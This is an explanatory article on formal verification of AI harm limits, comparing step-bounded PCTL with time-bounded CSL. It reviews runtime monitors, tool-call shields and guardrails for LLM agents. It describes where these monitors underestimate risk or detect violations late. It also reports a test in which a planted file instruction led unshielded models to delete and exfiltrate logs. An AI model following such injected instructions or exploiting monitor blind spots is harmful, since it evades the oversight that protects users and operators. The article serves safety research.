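# Limiting AI harm by steps or by time: step-bounded until in PCTL and time-bounded until in CSL

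## What do the step-bounded and time-bounded formulas say?

Probabilistic model checking is used to prove statements about how likely a system is to do something. An engineer describes the system as a mathematical model that moves at random between states and writes the statement in a formal logic. A program then works out whether the model satisfies the statement. For example, the statement might be that the probability of an artificial intelligence (AI) system causing harm within some horizon is at most p. The horizon is the limit within which harm counts, and p is called the harm threshold.

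Two logics from the 1990s can express this requirement. In probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) the horizon is a number of steps, k:

> P≤p [ true U≤k harm ]

In continuous stochastic logic (CSL) it is a length of time, t:

> P≤p [ true U[0,t] harm ]

The U stands for "until". A run satisfies "A until B" if B holds at some point and A holds at every moment before that. Here A is "true", a condition that every state meets, so the runs that satisfy the formula in square brackets are those that reach harm within the horizon. P≤p means that the total probability of those runs is at most p.

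If a system takes exactly one step every second, k steps last k seconds, and it makes little difference whether the engineer writes the step-bounded or the time-bounded formula. If steps vary in length, the two formulas express different requirements, because the same number of steps can take different amounts of time.

### Guaranteed-safe AI and the need for a horizon

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of approaches that give an AI system a quantitative safety guarantee. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier provides an auditable certificate that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. Because a proof about a bad model gives little assurance, the paper's definition also says the model should cover every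 future effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, err on the side of caution.

They name PCTL as one possible language for the specification. In their formal version, a specification is a function that takes a policy (the AI's rule for picking actions) and a world model, and returns a number between 0 and 1. The system qualifies if the verifier's result lies in a permissible set. For the harm requirement, the number is the probability of harm within the horizon, and the permissible set runs from 0 to p.

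Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that society could mandate a level of safety as a frequency of adverse events per year, but their formal world model doesn't include durations. It takes a state and an action and returns probabilities for the next state. A footnote uses a horizon of n steps to show how errors in the model add up: if the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a specification proved on the model holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at 0.001 and n at 1,000, that lower bound is about 0.37. How worrying this is depends on whether a thousand steps take a month or a second, which the formula doesn't specify.

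The until operator needs a bound to distinguish a dangerous system from a nearly safe one when both will eventually cause harm. Take a system that runs forever with a one-in-a-million chance of harm in every hour. The probability of at least one harm is about 0.9 percent over a year of 8,760 hours, about 8 percent over ten years, and 1 over an unlimited future. So the formula P≤p [ true U harm ], which puts no limit on the until, fails for every p below 1, and would also fail for a system a thousand times safer. *Probabilistic Model Checking*, a University of Oxford lecture course by Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, illustrates the difference between bounded and unbounded probabilities with a two-state chain. The chain reaches its second state with probability 1 in the long run, but for any time t there is some chance that it has not moved by then.

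### Counting steps: Markov chains and PCTL

The step-bounded formula is interpreted over a discrete-time Markov chain (DTMC). A DTMC has a finite set of states, a starting state, and a table of the probabilities of moving from each state to every other state, or staying put, in the next step. The probabilities out of each state add up to 1. Labels such as "harm" mark the states of interest. The chain is memoryless, meaning the probabilities for the next step depend only on the current state.

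A path is a sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, in which every move has a positive probability. To get the probability that a run begins with a particular finite stretch of path, one multiplies the probabilities of its moves. The meaning of the step-bounded until is then short enough to give exactly:

A path satisfies A U≤k B if B holds in some state sᵢ with i ≤ k and A holds in every state before sᵢ.

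The position i may be 0, so a path that starts in harm satisfies the formula immediately. P≤p holds in a starting state if the probabilities of all satisfying paths from that state add up to at most p.

A step-bounded formula is evaluated at a particular state of the chain, and one extra step at the beginning can change the result. Kwiatkowska and colleagues work through a small communication protocol that shows this. From its start state, the protocol moves in one step to a state in which it tries to send a message. There it succeeds with probability 0.98, waits a step with probability 0.01, and fails and restarts with probability 0.01. Suppose the formula requires success within two steps with probability greater than 0.98. It holds in the trying state, where the probability is 0.98 + 0.01 × 0.98 = 0.9898. It does not hold in the start state, because the first step is used to reach the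 trying state and the probability of success in the remaining step is exactly 0.98, which is not greater than 0.98.

The same lectures state that "harm within k steps has probability at most p" is equivalent to "with probability at least 1 − p, every state up to step k is free of harm". In PCTL the second version is P≥1−p [ G≤k ¬harm ], where G means "always" and ¬ means "not". This equivalence is useful for reading safety requirements because some documents favour one phrasing and some the other.

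A Markov decision process (MDP) extends a DTMC to include choices, such as those an AI agent makes. In each state, one or more actions are available, a rule called a scheduler picks one, and that action determines the probabilities of the next state. Once the scheduler is fixed, every path has a definite probability and the until formula has the same meaning as before. For an MDP, P≤p [ true U≤k harm ] is true if the probability of harm within k steps is at most p under every scheduler. The world model of Dalrymple and colleagues is similar to an MDP, but it adds observations and may return a set of probability distributions where the modeller does not want to commit to one. They propose treating human behaviour similarly: the model lists the possible behaviours without assigning them probabilities, and the verifier must check the specification against each.

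PCTL goes back to a 1994 article by Hansson and Jonsson, which extends computation tree logic, an older branching-time logic, with probabilities and time bounds. Their first example is a guarantee that, after a request, there is at least a 98 percent probability that a service follows within 2 seconds. The example is slightly odd for their logic, because they interpret formulas over discrete-time Markov chains, where each transition uses up one unit of the bound but has no set length in seconds. The modeller must decide how long a transition lasts to convert the 2 seconds into a value of k. If it lasts a second, k is 2; if it lasts a millisecond, k is 2,000, and the transition probabilities must also be those for a millisecond.

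That decision is part of the model, but the modeller can also leave it open. *Continuous-time Markov chains* (2010), a set of lecture slides that accompanies the model checker PRISM, gives two readings of a step in a DTMC or an MDP. A step can be an accurate unit of time, such as a clock tick in an embedded device, or the model can be "time-abstract", with no assumption about how long a transition takes. A bound of k steps limits the number of transitions under both readings, but it limits time only under the first.

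### Measuring time: exit rates, races and CSL

A continuous-time Markov chain (CTMC) has states and labels like a DTMC, but each transition carries a rate instead of a probability. The waiting time for a transition with rate r has an exponential distribution, so the transition fires within time t with probability 1 − e^(−rt), and the mean wait is 1/r. A rate of 2 per hour means a mean wait of half an hour. Exponential waiting is memoryless, which means the chance that the system leaves a state within the next minute doesn't depend on how long it has been there.

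When several transitions lead out of a state s, each has its own exponentially distributed waiting time, and the first to fire determines the next state. The time until some transition fires is also exponentially distributed, and its rate is the sum of the individual transition rates. This sum is called the exit rate, E(s), and the mean time spent in s is 1/E(s). The probability that a given transition fires first is its own rate divided by E(s), and which transition fires first is independent of how long the system stays in s.

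The PRISM lectures use a queue of jobs as their example. Jobs arrive at rate 3/2 and leave at rate 3. When the queue holds one job, the exit rate is 9/2, the mean time in that state is 2/9 of a time unit, and the next event is an arrival with probability 1/3.

One can therefore also describe a CTMC without a race. The system waits in state s for an exponential time with rate E(s), then jumps to a next state s′ with probability R(s,s′)/E(s), where R(s,s′) is the rate from s to s′. If one keeps the jumps and drops the waits, the result is a DTMC called the embedded chain, which has the same states and the same order of moves as the CTMC. An absorbing state, one that the system never leaves, has exit rate E(s) = 0, so the division is undefined. By convention, the embedded chain gives such a state a loop back to itself with probability 1.

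A path of a CTMC records the time spent in each state as well as the order of the states, so for any instant x one can look up where the system is. The time-bounded until has the same build as the step-bounded one, with instants in place of positions:

> A path satisfies A U[0,t] B if there is an instant x, between 0 and t, such that B holds in the state at x and A holds at every instant before x.

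Typical uses of the formula closely resemble harm requirements. An example in the PRISM lectures checks whether the probability that a workstation cluster's quality of service drops below an agreed minimum within 10 hours is less than 0.05. Replacing "below minimum" with "harm" and "less than" with "at most" gives the time-bounded requirement from the opening.

CSL is a little younger than PCTL, and its definition took longer to settle. Aziz, Sanwal and colleagues defined the first version, modelled partly on PCTL, in *Verifying Continuous Time Markov Chains* in 1996. It had only one comparison, "probability greater than c", which is enough because "at most c" is the negation of "greater than c". Its until operator could be longer than today's, joining a series of conditions, each with its own time interval. In their worked example, they ask whether a four-state chain moves from output a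 to output b within 4.0 seconds with a probability above 0.03. It does not, because the true probability is below 1/45 (about 0.022).

Their main result is that a computer can, in principle, always settle such questions. The probability is a sum of exponentials, and a program that only approximates it might never determine how it compares with the threshold c if the two were equal. Aziz and colleagues solve this problem with the Lindemann–Weierstrass theorem from transcendental number theory. The theorem implies that the sum either reduces to an algebraic number, which a program can compare with c exactly, or cannot equal a rational c, in which case a close enough approximation will show which is larger. They published a journal version, *Model-checking continuous-time Markov chains* (2000), four years later.

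Zhang, Jansen and colleagues (2012) note in *Efficient CSL Model Checking Using Stratification* that the procedure can give wrong results on chains whose transitions run against the order of the conditions in the formula. They supply a transformation that fixes this. A harm requirement is not affected if it has a single until with "true" before it and the harm states are absorbing.

Christel Baier, with Haverkort, Hermanns and Katoen, took the more important step for practical work in *Model-Checking Algorithms for Continuous-Time Markov Chains* (2003). Their until operator links only two conditions, as in the formulas here. Their algorithms approximate its probability in polynomial time, to a precision the user picks in advance, whereas the 1996 procedure could take longer than exponential time. They use uniformization, which turns the time limit into a sum over steps. Their version of CSL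 also has a long-run operator, which gives the share of time a system eventually spends in a given kind of state. This is useful for routers that break and get repaired, but of little use for irreversible harm, because any system that is certain to fail some day has a long-run share of 1 in the failed state.

### What comes before "until"

So far "true" has stood in front of the until, and the formula has counted every run that reaches harm in time. A narrower condition in that place counts fewer runs. Suppose that some states of the model carry the label "stopped", because a human has stepped in and halted the agent. The requirement

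> P≤p [ ¬stopped U≤k harm ]

then limits the probability of harm that arrives within k steps and before any human has stepped in. The time-bounded version is the same with U[0,t] in place of U≤k. The label only has to mark the states in which the agent is halted. It need not record whether anyone halted the agent in the past, because the until already covers every earlier moment of the run.

If the agent gets into trouble, a human halts it and then lets it continue, and it then causes harm, the run counts towards the harm probability with "true" on the left of the until, but not with "¬stopped". The requirement with "¬stopped" is therefore weaker, and any system that passes with "true" also passes with "¬stopped". An engineer might use "¬stopped" to measure how often the agent does damage before its supervisors react. It would be a mistake to use it to limit total harm, because harm that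 follows a careless restart would not be counted.

In continuous time, the meaning of a formula can depend on which state the agent is in at the exact instant of a jump. Suppose the agent first enters the harm state at noon. Under the definition that Baier and her co-authors used, and that Kwiatkowska and colleagues repeat, it is still in the old state at noon. Zhang and colleagues point out that it has to be in the new one. Either convention works for "true until harm". The formula "¬harm until harm" should mean the same thing, since "¬harm" merely spells out that the first harm has not yet happened. But under the old convention, the agent is in the harm state only after noon, so harm has no first instant. Before any instant at which harm holds, there are earlier ones at which it already holds, so "¬harm" cannot hold at every instant before. The formula therefore has probability 0 in every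 system that starts outside harm. Under the corrected convention, harm holds at noon itself and "¬harm" holds at every instant before, so the formula has its intended meaning.

### The three-state agent

The three-state agent, a CTMC with the states normal, risky and harm, is enough to compare the two kinds of horizon. In normal, the agent is doing routine work. In risky, it is in a situation from which it may either recover or do damage. Harm is absorbing, so a run that gets there stays there, and "has reached harm by time t" is the same as "is in harm at time t". The rates are invented, and chosen to make the arithmetic easy.

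| From | To | Rate per hour | Probability in the embedded chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| normal | risky | 1 | 1 |
| risky | normal | 99 | 0.99 |
| risky | harm | 1 | 0.01 |
| harm | harm | none | 1 |

The last column follows from the race between transitions. Normal has one transition, at rate 1 per hour, so its exit rate is 1 per hour, its mean stay is one hour, and the next state is always risky. Risky has two transitions, recovery at rate 99 and harm at rate 1, so its exit rate is 100 per hour and its mean stay is a hundredth of an hour, or 36 seconds. Recovery occurs first with probability 99/100 and harm with probability 1/100, however long the visit lasts.

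The agent gets through n visits to risky without harm with probability 0.99ⁿ, which is about 0.37 for a hundred visits and below 0.01 for five hundred. Harm eventually occurs with probability 1, so for this agent too, only a requirement with a horizon is useful. On average, harm occurs on the hundredth visit, after 200 steps of the embedded chain. In the CTMC, this takes 101 hours on average, because each of the hundred rounds averages one hour in normal and 36 seconds in risky.

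In one possible run, the agent works normally for 48 minutes, is in a risky state for 30 seconds, recovers, works normally for another 90 minutes, enters the risky state again, and causes harm after 10 seconds. In the embedded chain this is the path normal, risky, normal, risky, harm, which reaches harm at step 4 and so satisfies true U≤k harm for every k ≥ 4. In the CTMC harm comes after 2 hours, 18 minutes and 40 seconds, so the run satisfies true U[0,t] harm when t is three hours but not when t is two. If the agent had spent a week in normal before first entering the risky state, harm would still have come at step 4, because the embedded chain counts each stay in a state as one step, however long it lasts.

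## What counts as one step when the system is an AI agent?

In the three-state example, each change of state is one step by definition. A real AI agent has no single natural step. A language model writes text one word fragment at a time, the software around it sends tool calls (requests to run a command, change a file or make a payment), and the user sees only whole tasks. Whoever writes the safety property must choose a unit, and researchers have chosen different ones. Depending on the unit, "within k steps" can limit the length of a text, a number of seconds or a number of actions.

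### One generated token

Large language models (LLMs) produce text in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) treats each new token as a step. Its tool, LLMChecker, builds a DTMC in which a state is the text so far and a transition adds one token, with the probability the LLM assigns to that token. The user supplies an opening phrase, a maximum number of new tokens, and a method for scoring a text as a whole number, for example by counting male and female terms. The model checker Storm then computes the probability of reaching a text with a given score.

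If a model has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, an opening phrase has about a billion possible two-token continuations. LLMChecker therefore keeps only the most likely tokens at each step, adding them until their probabilities reach a chosen total or their number reaches a cap. It sends all other continuations to an absorbing leftover state.

Even with this shortcut, the horizons in the experiments are only 2 to 10 tokens. For Mistral-7B, the opening "The player won because" and a horizon of five tokens, the chain had about 255,000 states and took more than 13 hours to build and check. The probability of a male-leaning continuation was 0.0365, against 0.0030 for a female-leaning one. In a copyright test, Gross and colleagues gave two models the first words of Nabokov's *Lolita*. The probability of a close match to the original after five tokens was 0.33 for Gemma-7B and 0.06 for the smaller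 Gemma-2B.

The leftover state matters when such a number is checked against a harm threshold. The Mistral run kept about 80 percent of the probability at each step. If the share was exactly 80 percent, only 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent, is still in the modelled part after five tokens. Some of the leftover texts may be male-leaning, so 0.0365 is a lower limit on the true probability. A lower limit can prove that a model exceeds the harm threshold, but not that it stays below it.

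A horizon in tokens suits harms in the text itself, such as a copied passage. It is awkward for an agent that acts through tools, because one action can take hundreds of tokens. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026), a later paper on whether language models can produce harmful text, also uses a DTMC and PCTL, but with an "eventually" operator that has no step limit.

### A clock tick for a car, an action for a robot

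*PROBGUARD* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that estimates how likely a running agent is to stay safe. Engineers choose yes-or-no facts about the agent and its surroundings, and each combination of answers is a state. They record runs of the agent and count how often each state follows each other state, which gives the transition probabilities of a DTMC. During a later run, PRISM computes the probability that the agent, starting from its current state, never enters an unsafe one. If that probability is below a limit θ, the monitor raises an alarm or intervenes.

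Wang and colleagues apply this method to a simulated car and a simulated household robot, and define a step differently for each. For the car, a step is one 100-millisecond control cycle of the driving software. One of their traffic rules requires the car to start moving within 100 steps, or 10 seconds, of a green light if the way is clear. They enforce this rule by adding a counter to the model. The green light sets the counter to 100, and each cycle lowers it by one. If it reaches zero before the car moves, the model enters an absorbing violation state.

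The countdown measures time correctly because all cycles have the same length. This is the clock-tick interpretation of a step from the PRISM lectures. A DTMC of this kind can also use self-loops to represent how long a state lasts. If the probability of staying in a state for another cycle is 0.999, the mean stay is 1,000 cycles, or 100 seconds.

Each car model was learned from only 30 recorded runs. With θ at 0.3, the monitor gave a warning before every violation in seven test scenarios and no false alarms in a separate set of safe runs. The average warning time ranged from 0.01 to 15.84 seconds across scenarios. A warning of 0.01 seconds is useless because the monitor needs about 0.1 seconds to compute. With θ at 0.7, the longest average warning time rose to 38.66 seconds, but the false-alarm rate was 100 percent, so the warnings provided little information.

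For the household robot, a step is one action of an LLM agent, such as picking up an object or opening a cupboard, however long it takes. Wang and colleagues again recorded 30 runs per task. Without the monitor, 40.63 percent of runs were unsafe and the agent completed 59.38 percent of its tasks. The monitor cut unsafe runs to 2.60 percent when it stopped the agent at any safety estimate below 0.9, but the agent then completed 10.42 percent of its tasks. When the monitor instead added a warning to the agent's prompt, 14.07 percent of runs were unsafe and the agent completed 47.74 percent of its tasks.

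Small steps make a model harder to learn. The car stays in the same state in more than 99.9 percent of cycles, and some moves between states have a probability below one in 100,000, so short recordings contain few of the moves that matter. Wang and colleagues calculate that 185 to 1,016 runs would be enough to estimate the probability that the car stays safe, with an error of at most 0.1 at 95 percent confidence. They acknowledge that their 30 runs are too few for this. Even an error of 0.1 would be far too large for checking a harm threshold of, say, 0.01.

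Other work on LLM agents also counts actions or decisions. *SafetyDrift* (2026) estimates a Markov chain over five levels of risk from 285 recorded runs, which average about eight steps each. The runs contain 2,375 transitions, one per agent step. An agent at the "mild" level has a 13 percent chance of moving directly to a violation at the next step. In *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025), each step is one decision, in which an LLM chooses an action in an MDP, and Storm checks the result against PCTL safety properties.

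### Ten minutes away from the stove

In the main example in the paper by Wang and colleagues, a robot must not be out of the kitchen for more than 10 minutes while the stove is on. The robot's actions vary in length, so a countdown in steps would not measure minutes. Wang and colleagues instead use a third label, "elapsed ≥ T", alongside "stove on" and "agent in kitchen". A clock outside the chain makes this label true once the absence has lasted for the time T. A state is unsafe when the stove is on, the robot is out of the kitchen and "elapsed ≥ T" is true.

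This turns a real-time requirement into an ordinary PCTL property, but it leaves out how much of the 10 minutes has passed. A robot that left the kitchen five seconds ago is in the same state as one that left nine and a half minutes ago, so the chain gives both the same probability of breaking the rule.

Suppose, for example, that every action takes 30 seconds and that after each action away from the kitchen the robot has a one-in-ten chance of going back. It breaks the rule if it stays away for 20 actions, which has probability 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12. A chain learned from many such runs gives 0.12 throughout the absence, but after 19 actions the true probability of breaking the rule is 0.9. A monitor with θ = 0.7 would do nothing, because it would still estimate the probability of staying safe at 0.88 when it is really 0.1.

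Long actions can also delay detection, because ProbGuard works out the current state only once per decision. If the robot goes on a 12-minute errand as a single action, the limit passes in the middle of a step, and the monitor detects the unsafe state two minutes late.

Splitting the label into ten one-minute intervals would help with the first error, since the chain could then assign a higher risk to a longer absence. But it would also multiply the number of states, and engineers would need more recorded runs to estimate the transitions between them. The probabilities would still apply only to the speed at which the robot worked in the recordings. Wang and colleagues note more generally that if the chosen facts omit something that affects the future, the estimated risk can be wrong, and their statistical guarantee doesn't cover that error.

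### One executed tool call

Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents*, count a tool call as a step only if it runs. They place a filter, called a shield, between an LLM and its tools. The shield has a list of the types of call permitted in each state. The list always includes a "halt" call, which ends the task and hands control to a human. In their tests with live LLMs, the shield blocks a forbidden call and prompts the model for another, and the task ends after four blocked calls in a row. Blocked calls don't count as steps because they have no effect on the files or accounts the agent works with.

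The shield comes with a certificate, an upper limit on the probability of reaching an unsafe state within T executed calls. This is the step-bounded harm requirement from the first section, with T in place of k. The calculation runs backwards from the end of the task. With no calls left, the risk is 1 in an unsafe state and 0 in any other. With k calls left, the risk in a state is the average risk of the possible next states with k − 1 calls left, for the worst call the shield permits. Baheri and Wei estimate the transition probabilities from logs, and at each stage they use the most dangerous probabilities compatible with the logs. In their experiments, the limit holds with 95 percent confidence for any LLM behind the shield.

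They first tested it with T = 16 on a grid of 49 cells, where the agent has to get from one corner to the opposite one around a block of nine unsafe cells. A shield built from 12,000 logged episodes had a certificate of 0.072. Because they had designed the grid, they could compute the exact worst-case risk, which was 0.009. A controller that tried to cause harm succeeded in about 1 percent of 40,000 episodes. They then repeated the construction with 100 fresh sets of logs at each of two sizes, and the true risk never exceeded the certificate.

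The other test environment was a small file system, with T = 10. The agent could cause harm by deleting files and then sending data out, or by changing permissions in a protected directory before getting confirmation and then writing or deleting something there. The logs came from 4,000 episodes of a careful scripted agent and contained neither kind of harm. A shield that treated the log frequencies as the true probabilities certified a risk of zero, but an adversary then caused harm every time. Baheri and Wei's shield treats a call as potentially harmful in any state where the logs never show it. This shield stopped the adversary while forbidding only 4.2 percent of state-call combinations.

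They also ran seven controllers in this file system for 150 episodes each. One was the scripted agent, and the other six were three sizes of the open model Qwen2.5, each at two randomness settings. In 39 of each controller's 150 episodes, a file contained a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and mail them out. Without the shield, the share of unsafe episodes ranged from zero to 84.7 percent across controllers. With it, none of the 1,050 episodes was unsafe, which puts the average unsafe rate below 0.29 percent at 95 percent confidence. One mid-sized model also raised its success rate from 3.3 to 38.7 percent with the shield, because it went back for the missing confirmation after the shield blocked its call.

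Counting executed calls makes sense for irreversible actions, since a call that never runs can't delete anything. But the count is a poor measure of time. With up to three refusals before each permitted call, ten steps can take between ten and forty model replies. The certificate also covers only one task. If an agent carried out ten separate tasks, each with a certificate of 0.072, the combined limit would be 1 − 0.928¹⁰, or about 0.53.

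Whether two of the certificate's assumptions hold also depends on the kind of harm. The first is that halting is always safe. This is reasonable for a file system, but if a robot halts in the hallway while the stove is on, the stove stays on. The second is that the next state depends only on the current state and the call. Baheri and Wei tested this by checking whether the state before the current one also affected the next state, and found no sign that it did in 15 testable cases from the file system. When they removed the fact "has confirmation" from the model, the test detected a violation in 4 of 7 cases. They did not test whether the time since the last call affects the next state.

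They also calculate that if this assumption fails and earlier history can shift the next-state probabilities by up to η in total, the limit rises by at most Tη/2. With η at 0.01 and T at 10, that is 0.05, as much as the entire risk budget in the file-system test.

The hazard analysis in *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) uses a narrower unit. It counts only "safety-critical opportunities", the points at which an agent could break a safety constraint, and not the dialogue turns in between. An agent might meet a hundred of these in an afternoon or in a year. In *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, Tuan and Sanyal (2026) propose to verify that a property holds with a given probability over all runs of length at most k, but they do not define how much work one step covers. One of their example properties, that a bank's agent must eventually file a report on any transaction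 above $10,000, has no deadline in steps or in days as written.

### Limiting harm one action at a time

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses the shortest possible horizon, a single proposed action. It assumes that nobody knows the true model of the world. The system keeps a collection of theories and weights each by its prior plausibility and how well it fits the data. When the agent proposes an action, a guardrail finds the highest probability of harm that any still-plausible theory gives, and rejects the action if that probability exceeds a limit C.

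The experiment by Bengio and colleagues shows that limiting the harm probability of each action can still leave a high probability of harm over a whole run. The agent chooses repeatedly among ten options with unknown rewards, for up to 25 actions, and a reward above a certain size causes an explosion that ends the episode. For comparison, they included a guardrail that calculates exact harm probabilities from the true theory. Even with this guardrail and the limit C set at 0.1, the agent often set off an explosion. They explain in a footnote that if each of 25 actions has a harm probability of 0.1, the probability of at least one harm is 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 0.93.

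A limit per action can be converted into a limit for a horizon of k actions. If every action has a harm probability of at most C, whatever happened before it, the probability of harm within k actions is at most k × C. Setting C to p/k therefore keeps the total at or below p. In the experiment, a limit of 0.1 for the whole episode would mean setting C to 0.004. The designer must know the maximum number of actions in advance, and the more actions the agent may take, the stricter the guardrail must be on each one.

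Even a strict guardrail of this kind covers only harm that follows from a proposed action, so it misses harm that develops while the agent is waiting. This makes no difference in the experiment, because nothing explodes unless the agent acts.

### Harm per act and harm per hour

Some harms depend on how many times an agent does something. If each irreversible call, such as a payment or a deletion, does harm with probability h, then the probability that at least one of n independent calls does harm is 1 − (1 − h)ⁿ, however long they take. Other harms depend on how long a dangerous condition lasts, such as how long a stove is left on in an empty kitchen or a password stays in a public file. If such a condition leads to harm at a constant rate λ per hour, the probability of harm after x hours of exposure is 1 − e^(−λx), however many actions the agent takes in that time.

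The embedded chain of the three-state agent fits both kinds of harm. One in a hundred visits to the risky state ends in harm. This might be because the agent makes one attempt to recover per visit and 1 percent of attempts go wrong, so the harm comes from an act. It might also be because harm occurs at a rate of 1 per hour while the agent is in the risky state, as in the CTMC of the first section.

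The difference appears when recovery slows, for example from 99 to 49.5 per hour. If harm comes from the act of recovering, the probability of harm per visit stays at 0.01, but if it comes from exposure, the probability rises to 1/50.5, or about 0.02. An engineer who has recorded only the order of the states can't tell which case applies, so they can't predict the effect of the slowdown. Recording how long each visit lasted would help to distinguish the two cases.

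The natural requirement is a step-bounded until for harm per act, with each potentially harmful call counted as one step, and a time-bounded until for harm from exposure. An agent can cause both kinds of harm, and they can be combined by measuring both in time. If the agent makes potentially harmful calls at a rate of *a* per hour, each with a small probability *h* of harm, the calls add roughly *a* × *h* to the hourly rate of harm, so a faster agent can exceed a time-based threshold that a slower one meets.

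*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) describes harmful actions as occurring at random moments in continuous time, at a rate that depends on a hidden and changing condition of the agent. Human review changes how often they occur. In that paper, "exposure" is a factor for how large the damage from a harmful event is, not the length of time a danger exists.

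### How long agents' steps last

Recent measurements can be used to estimate how long a given number of steps takes. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) analyses about 4,300 sessions with the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, which 43 developers recorded during their own work between September 2025 and June 2026. It defines a step as one LLM call together with any tool calls that result from it. A request is everything the agent does in response to one user instruction, so it is the closest thing in the data to an unattended run. A session can contain many requests and the pauses between them.

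| Duration | Median | Mean | 90th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM's reply, per step | 4.9 s | 11.5 s | 20.2 s | 1.3 min |
| Tool calls, per step | 0.1 s | 16.8 s | 10.0 s | 3.2 min |
| Request | 38.3 s | 4.3 min | 6.4 min | 43.9 min |
| Session | 5.1 min | 8.2 h | 5.9 h | 206.5 h |

These figures give a mean step of about 28 seconds, so 100 steps take about 47 minutes on average. If all 100 had a reply and tool calls of median length, they would take only about 8 minutes. For the simulated car of Wang and colleagues, 100 steps take 10 seconds. If each token counts as a step, 100 steps take 2 to 3 seconds at the median writing speeds of the two coding agents. The median agent step in the data produces 214 tokens, more than twenty times the longest horizon in the LLMChecker experiments.

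With these agents, it takes many steps for long and short ones to average out. Only 4 percent of tool calls last longer than a minute, but they account for 85 percent of the time spent on tool calls. A batch of 100 calls contains about four of these long calls on average. If they occurred independently, it would be normal for one batch to contain two and another six, and the second batch could easily take three times as long.

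The number of steps per task also varies. Requests in the TraceLab data average 8.8 LLM calls and 10.8 tool calls, but the median request has 2 tool calls and the 99th percentile is 113. *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (2026) covers 994 prompts to software agents and reports an average of 3.76 assistant turns per prompt, less than half TraceLab's average number of LLM calls per request. The median per episode was 4.5 turns for testing tasks and one turn for understanding code. The two data sets cover different users and may not divide a run into turns in the same way.

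Long sessions are the difficult case for a per-action limit. The 99th percentile of session length is 1,438 tool calls. To keep the probability of harm in a session that long below 0.01 with the method of Bengio and colleagues, the limit C would have to be about 0.000007 per call.

Waiting for the user takes up 92.3 percent of total session time. The agent takes no steps during these pauses, so they don't count toward a step bound, but a server it has left open to the internet stays open. The pauses can therefore contribute more to harm from exposure than the time the agent spends working.

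A real-time horizon can also be too short to be informative. *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk* (2026) evaluates a banking agent over 0.75 seconds, which it describes as a narrow operational window within a much longer assurance period. In the TraceLab data, the median LLM reply alone takes more than six times as long as that window.

### Agents and continuous-time models

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have checked a CSL property on a model of an LLM agent. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing the safety of such agents. Thirteen use some form of temporal logic, and the logics they name include PCTL but not CSL. The review classifies only one of the 38, ProbGuard, as probabilistic. It also concludes that the guarantees from runtime monitoring cover only single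 steps or short horizons. Its collection is incomplete, since repeating the search found ten relevant earlier works that the first search had missed.

Some publications come close to applying CSL to AI agents. *Verification and External Parameter Inference for Stochastic World Models* (2025) includes CTMCs and CSL in its formal definitions, but these cover stochastic world models in general rather than AI agents specifically. *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI* (2026) assigns exponentially distributed delays to an agent's proposals and to events in its environment. The first delay to run out determines what happens next, as in a CTMC.

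Studies are lacking even though the data exist, since Claude Code and Codex timestamp every event in their logs. Once an engineer has assigned the events to states, they can estimate the rate from one state to another by dividing the number of such moves by the total time spent in the first state. The method of Wang and colleagues already requires the same count of moves, but divides it by the number of steps that start in the first state. To use time instead, the engineer would also have to decide whether to count the time the agent spends waiting for its user.

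## When do a step limit and a time limit give different verdicts?

In the three-state agent, one round from normal to risky and back takes two steps and lasts 1.01 hours on average. Ten rounds take 20 steps and about 10 hours, so for the agent as first defined, a horizon of k = 20 steps and a horizon of t = 10 hours are almost interchangeable.

If an agent starts in the normal state and does no harm, it visits the risky state ten times in 20 embedded steps. The probability of harm within 20 steps is therefore 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.096.

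The time-bounded figure takes a little more work. Let u(t) be the probability that an agent now in normal causes no harm within t hours, and v(t) the same probability for an agent now in risky. The rates give two equations:

> u′ = −u + v
>
> v′ = 99u − 100v

Both probabilities start at 1, and the solution for an agent in normal is u(t) ≈ 1.0001 e^(−0.0099t) − 0.0001 e^(−101t). The second term becomes negligible within minutes. After 10 hours, u is about 0.906, so the probability of harm is about 0.094.

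With a harm threshold of 0.1, the agent meets both requirements. With a threshold of 0.095, it fails the step-bounded one and meets the time-bounded one, but the two probabilities of harm differ so little that few engineers would care. They differ much more when the speed changes.

### Changing the agent's speed

| Change to the rates | Harm within 20 steps | Harm within 10 hours |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.096 | 0.094 |
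| all rates ten times lower | 0.096 | 0.0098 |
| all rates ten times higher | 0.096 | 0.63 |
| only normal to risky ten times higher | 0.096 | 0.60 |
| normal to risky and risky to harm ten times higher, recovery still 99 per hour | 0.62 | 0.9998 |

The step-bounded probability depends only on which transition happens first in each state, and multiplying all rates by ten doesn't change those odds. The time-bounded probability changes because the fast agent does in 10 hours what the original does in 100. With a harm threshold of 0.1, the fast agent passes the step-bounded requirement but clearly fails the time-bounded one. With a threshold of 0.05, the slow agent fails the step-bounded requirement but passes the time-bounded one.

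The last row matters most for an AI agent under human supervision. Suppose that recovery means a human stepping in, which happens at a rate of 99 per hour and so takes about 36 seconds on average. Multiplying all rates by ten also makes the human ten times faster, cutting that average to 3.6 seconds. If only the agent speeds up, it enters the risky state ten times as often, and each visit ends in harm with probability 10/109, or about 0.092, instead of 0.01. The probability of harm within ten visits is then 1 − (99/109)¹⁰, or about 0.62. Over 10 hours harm is almost certain, because the mean time to harm falls by a factor of about 85, from 101 hours to 1.19 hours.

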